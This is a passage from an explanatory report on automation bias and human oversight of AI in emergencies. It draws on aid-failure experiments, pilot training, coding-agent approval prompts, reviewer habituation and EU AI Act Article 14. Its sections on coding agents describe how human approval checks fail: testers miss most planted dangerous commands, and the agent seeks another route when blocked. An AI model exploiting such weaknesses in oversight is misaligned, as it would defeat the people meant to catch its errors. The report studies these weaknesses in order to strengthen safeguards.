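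| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Altogether, 20% of the students without an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those with one. These percentages are based on only 11 errors, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make errors significantly more common, although the researchers had expected it to.

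Among the students who received 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen the early failure opened 97% of the readings needed to verify the diagnoses, and the others opened 92%. The additional checking did not take significantly longer. The early failure also sharply reduced students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed thorough throughout, so trust was again a poor predictor of behaviour.

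### Looking without seeing

In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, although 13 of 14 students working without one identified the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to discover the error. The students who discovered the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who followed the aid went through the readings at their usual speed.

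To find out why, the researchers in the 88-student experiment stopped the simulation right after the final diagnosis and asked the students what they had seen. Five of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow had been much lower.

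This limits what a rule about checking can achieve. If the software had made students open every reading before continuing, it could have prevented at most seven of the 18 errors in the smaller experiment. A better rule might require people to write down what a reading shows before they see the machine's diagnosis, since doing that properly requires them to take the reading in. But this takes time, and people in a hurry might copy the numbers without thinking about them.

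*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* claims that training cannot prevent automation bias. That is true if "prevent" means "eliminate", because two students still followed a wrong diagnosis after seeing the aid fail. But a fall from 20% to 5% would be well worth having.

Training could also include too many failures. If an aid is wrong once in 100 cases in use but fails in every fifth training exercise, trainees may learn to reject good advice, so trainers should also measure how often trainees do this.

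### Training pilots for surprise

Pilots can practise making sense of a surprise, as the crew of Flight 447 had to, if they do not know in advance what will go wrong. In an experiment by Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft largely unfamiliar to them. Ten knew what would fail and practised the same failure several times in a row. The other ten knew only to expect a problem, and the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing.

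The second group took longer to identify the failures during practice. Both groups then faced a surprise problem in which one engine gradually lost power during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots whose practice had been unpredictable understood and handled the problem better. They also used throttle and airspeed more effectively, according to PsyPost (2018). An instructor who never tested them on anything new would have seen their slower progress in practice as a disadvantage.

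Another test was closer to asking pilots to cross-check a machine. After take-off, the displayed airspeed fell below the true airspeed by one more knot every second. Pilots could discover this by comparing the display with the aircraft's pitch, climb rate or ground speed. The unpredictable practice, which had been about handling uneven thrust, made no significant difference to how well they detected the false reading. With ten pilots in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the result resembles the one from Berlin.

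To practise recovering from a stall, pilots may have to ignore correct alarms that they should normally obey, and some instructors worry that this teaches them to respond late. In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, Landman, Mol and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of the exercise on 40 airline pilots. Half flew into the stall themselves, while the others started from a paused simulation and had to recover as soon as it resumed.

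In an unexpected stall afterwards, the pilots who had flown past the alarms into stalls began to lower the nose after an average of 2.4 seconds, and the others after 2.5. The exercise had evidently not taught the first group to wait, although they did feel more time pressure. The pilots then judged whether each of six situations was a stall, including two in which the stall warning was false. The first group did somewhat better, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, seeing how a stall develops may help pilots judge whether a warning is right, which would be more useful than a general instruction to trust or distrust it.

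### Stress and a wrong aid together

The students in Berlin used a faulty aid but were in no danger, and the stress inoculation studies measured anxiety and performance without testing whether people checked automated advice, so combining the two sets of results would be risky. People under threat may fall back on familiar responses, so training with failures could work especially well if checking has become one of them. But stress also impairs working memory, so a frightened operator might open every reading out of habit and take in even less than the students did.

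An experiment with four groups could settle this. One group would receive stress training, another would practice with a failing aid, a third would do both and the fourth would do neither. Everyone would then get the same wrong diagnosis while expecting something unpleasant, such as the loss of oxygen that Kamphuis's teams feared. The researchers would record which readings people opened, what they remembered of them and whether they followed the diagnosis. They would need about 75 people in each group, as in the evacuation test proposed earlier, to detect a fall in errors from 20% to 5%.

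They would also have to test people again months later. Manzey and colleagues measured an improvement in checking that lasted for the two hours of their experiment, but a ship's crew may go through an entire deployment before an aid gives dangerously wrong advice.

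## What the findings predict for people overseeing AI in an emergency

None of the experiments so far put people in charge of a current AI system during a real emergency, so any prediction has to be based on experiments with simpler aids in safer settings. Suppose a river is flooding a city, an AI system recommends which streets to evacuate, and a duty officer has to approve each recommendation.

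The best-supported prediction is that the officer's checks will become shorter. The medical students spent less time checking each drug in complex cases, and the luggage screeners searched less under a shorter time limit.

The officer will probably also give the AI's answer more weight. Time limits increased reliance in the drone, face-matching and pathology experiments, though only modestly in the last two. The prediction is weaker for advice the officer has to request, because some of the hurried missile planners failed to ask for it.

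In an emergency, errors may become larger without becoming more frequent. An officer who would have followed a wrong flood map anyway might rely on it more heavily and evacuate ten wrong streets instead of five. The only evidence for this is the pathology experiment, where the difference could have been due to chance.

If the AI suddenly fails, the officer will probably recover slowly. After hours of approving recommendations, the officer may not know which roads are already under water. Even when airline pilots had practised an emergency, they handled it less well if it came unexpectedly, and the crew of Flight 447 never recovered from a stall. This evidence is sounder than the pathology comparison, but it comes from cockpits and driving simulators, so applying it to a control room requires more extrapolation.

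Danger could have the opposite effect on people who can safely wait and would themselves be harmed by bad advice, as in the virtual-height experiment. This may apply to a rescue driver deciding whether to cross a bridge that the AI has marked as safe. The duty officer, by contrast, is safe in an office, and every minute of delay endangers somebody else.

### When more reliance does harm

Rushed reviewers may miss more of the AI's errors but also overrule fewer of its right answers. The earlier formula for joint accuracy, rewritten to count errors, combines the two effects:

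joint error = AI's error rate × share of its errors missed + AI's success rate × share of its right answers overruled

As an invented example, suppose that calm reviewers miss 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrule 4% of its right answers, while rushed reviewers miss 80% and overrule 1%. Suppose also that the AI is wrong in 5% of cases normally and 20% in the emergency.

| AI's error rate | Reviewers | AI errors that get through | Right answers overruled | Joint error |
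| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Calm | 2% | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| 5% | Rushed | 4% | 0.95% | 4.95% |
| 20% | Calm | 8% | 3.2% | 11.2% |
| 20% | Rushed | 16% | 0.8% | 16.8% |

When the AI is wrong 5% of the time, rushed reviewers make slightly fewer errors in total than unhurried ones, but they miss twice as many of the AI's errors. At that error rate, rushing does more harm overall if missing an AI error is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as overruling a right answer. When the AI is wrong more than about 7% of the time, rushed reviewers also make more errors in total.

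Approving everything unread would give a joint error rate of 5% on ordinary days and 20% in the emergency. The calm reviewers therefore slightly increase errors on ordinary days but remove almost half of them in the emergency. An organization that judged its reviewers on ordinary days could easily conclude that it didn't need them.

### Emergency medical services

An AI's error rate can rise in an emergency because its information gets worse. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US emergency medical clinicians, and 19 described information degrading as it passed from the caller through the dispatcher to the crew. One had gone to several patients reported to have abdominal pain and found them in full cardiac arrest. An AI advising from the dispatcher's notes would make the same mistake. The crew could correct it because they can see the patient, but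 a supervisor reading the same notes could not.

The clinicians rarely used AI during calls, so their concerns are mostly predictions. Nineteen worried about accuracy, and nine warned of over-reliance and the loss of skills, especially among less experienced colleagues. Four thought AI might take too long to use, particularly if they had to check its answers against another source. A crew with no time to check an answer must either follow it unchecked or ignore it, and the interviews cannot show which they would do.

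### Approval prompts from AI agents

Coding agents provide more data on how people oversee current AI, though in everyday work rather than emergencies. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands to complete a programming task, and it often asks the user's permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably safe.

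Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command to see whether they would notice. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own work at risk, and Anthropic was using the result to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, people at work would have to reject dangerous commands at nearly four times the testers' rate to catch half of them.

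People may overestimate how careful they are. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 47.7% of 107 software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. In interviews, practitioners said time pressure was one factor in how closely they oversaw an agent.

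Reading approval prompts carefully isn't always enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a prompt may show a short command that runs a script, but not what the script does.

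Some evidence suggests that people's oversight of AI also changes over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in 2025. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. People also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their latest reviews than in their earliest. Their approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so they were not simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habituation is a likelier explanation than better AI code, because people commented less as they approved more. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the study did not measure its quality directly.

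None of these people were in an emergency, but the results suggest that reviewers may already check so little that an emergency could not reduce their checking much further. If a reviewer already misses 86% of dangerous commands, the miss rate can rise by at most 14 percentage points.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the system's output and stop the system in a safe state. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

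Awareness is probably the weakest of these protections. Most of the students in Berlin who received only a warning still missed the first fault their aid did not report. The article requires oversight to match the risks and the context, but it sets no minimum time for a check and no maximum number of cases per person. A provider could argue that a warning on the screen is enough, but a regulator could reply that nobody can oversee a system effectively with five seconds per case.

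The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face on a camera. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are important because a colleague who merely countersigns adds little. Police and border authorities can be exempt if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. Annex III, as given in *AI Act Documents*, includes systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch ambulances or triage emergency patients. The EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law of July 2026, published in the Official Journal of the European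 Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026.

The Act also makes an exception for emergencies. According to the European Commission's *Recital 130*, police and civil protection authorities may in justified cases start using a high-risk system without prior authorization, provided they request authorization during or soon after use. This could save lives if the system works well. But people may then have to oversee an unfamiliar system that nobody has formally assessed in the middle of an emergency.

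### How good is the evidence for safeguards?

Safeguards can make people's reliance on AI less appropriate. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention made reliance more appropriate, five found that it made reliance less appropriate, and six found no clear effect.

Limits on how much people must review have the firmest basis, because a person can check only so much in a given time. Anthropic's finding that testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session also supports such limits. But testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, so a limit gives people time to check without ensuring that they do.

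Some experiments, mainly on luggage screening, support asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the AI's answer, but this takes time and requires a reviewer who can do the task. An experienced flood officer can guess which streets are in danger, but few users could write an agent's program before reading it. They may be able to judge the agent's plan instead. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans may have been unwanted rather than dangerous, so the higher rejection rate is not evidence that people catch more dangers this way.

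With risk-based sampling, people review the cases most likely to be wrong. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes screening by risk as the only approach claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, and reports finding no product that used it. Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default for many users in August 2026, is now close to this. An automated check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the rest. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. In the test with 1,053 commands, the check blocked 89%.

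Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check flags 89% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones. People would see about 11 prompts instead of 1,000, and about one in 12 would be dangerous. They would have far more time for each prompt and a better reason to read it. But the 1% is invented, and Anthropic did not report how many safe commands its check blocked in the test. Reviewers would still need a random sample of the commands the check lets through.

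Drills are better supported by evidence than most safeguards, because trainees who had seen an aid fail later caught more of its failures, though mainly the kind they had practised. The emergency clinicians also believe in drills. One told Hou and colleagues that under stress, "we follow the level of our training". They cite an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient under high stress. The paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist actions, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. People might therefore still carry out a check under stress if it is a rehearsed step on a checklist. Interpreting an unexpected result is harder to rehearse, and some of the students in Berlin opened the right readings without taking them in.

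There seem to be no published trials of a safe default for when nobody can check. Such a default works only if a safe option exists. A coding agent can usually stop and wait, but an air-defence crew that holds fire may let a missile through. Handing control back to a person isn't necessarily safe either, as Flight 447 showed. Claude Code returns to asking the user to approve each action if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then takes over just when the agent has been having trouble, although a programming task can wait while the user catches up.

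People may also avoid choosing a default in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Those who could write standing rules set most of them to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions during the day. Their rules blocked fewer overreaching actions than approving each action or having an AI review it.

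Calling in reserve reviewers also seems to be untested. Twenty more trained people would increase capacity immediately, but they would need recent practice and access to independent evidence. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers to prevent habituation, but did not test this. Rotation might also keep more people in practice.

An organization might use other AI systems as its reserve. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 people advice from one or more AI advisers on questions such as whether a person earned over $50,000. Each adviser was right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five improved accuracy no further. People over-relied on the advice when the advisers largely agreed, and one dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. Several systems that share a fault could therefore be worse than one. Agreement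 between Patriot batteries similarly strengthened belief in a missile that did not exist.

### From simple aids to present AI

Most of the aids in the older experiments gave a label, a number or a short recommendation. Current AI systems also explain their answers fluently and can keep arguing for them. An explanation might point the flood officer to a river gauge that contradicts the recommendation. It might also persuade the officer that a wrong answer is right, and reading it takes time the officer could have spent checking the gauge. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, the advisers gave explanations written by a language model, but the participants were not in an emergency, so the results cannot show which effect would be stronger under pressure.

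Current AI systems are also often more accurate than their reviewers. If the AI in the earlier example were wrong only 1% of the time, the calm reviewers would raise the combined error rate to about 4.4%, almost entirely by overruling correct answers. Reviewing every case would then make sense only if the AI's remaining errors were far more harmful than the ones the reviewers introduced.

That calculation assumes people catch the same share of errors however good the AI is, which may be too optimistic. In Anthropic's test, human testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check also caught, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. Six is a small number, but if the pattern holds generally, the errors that remain as AI improves will be the ones people are least able to catch.
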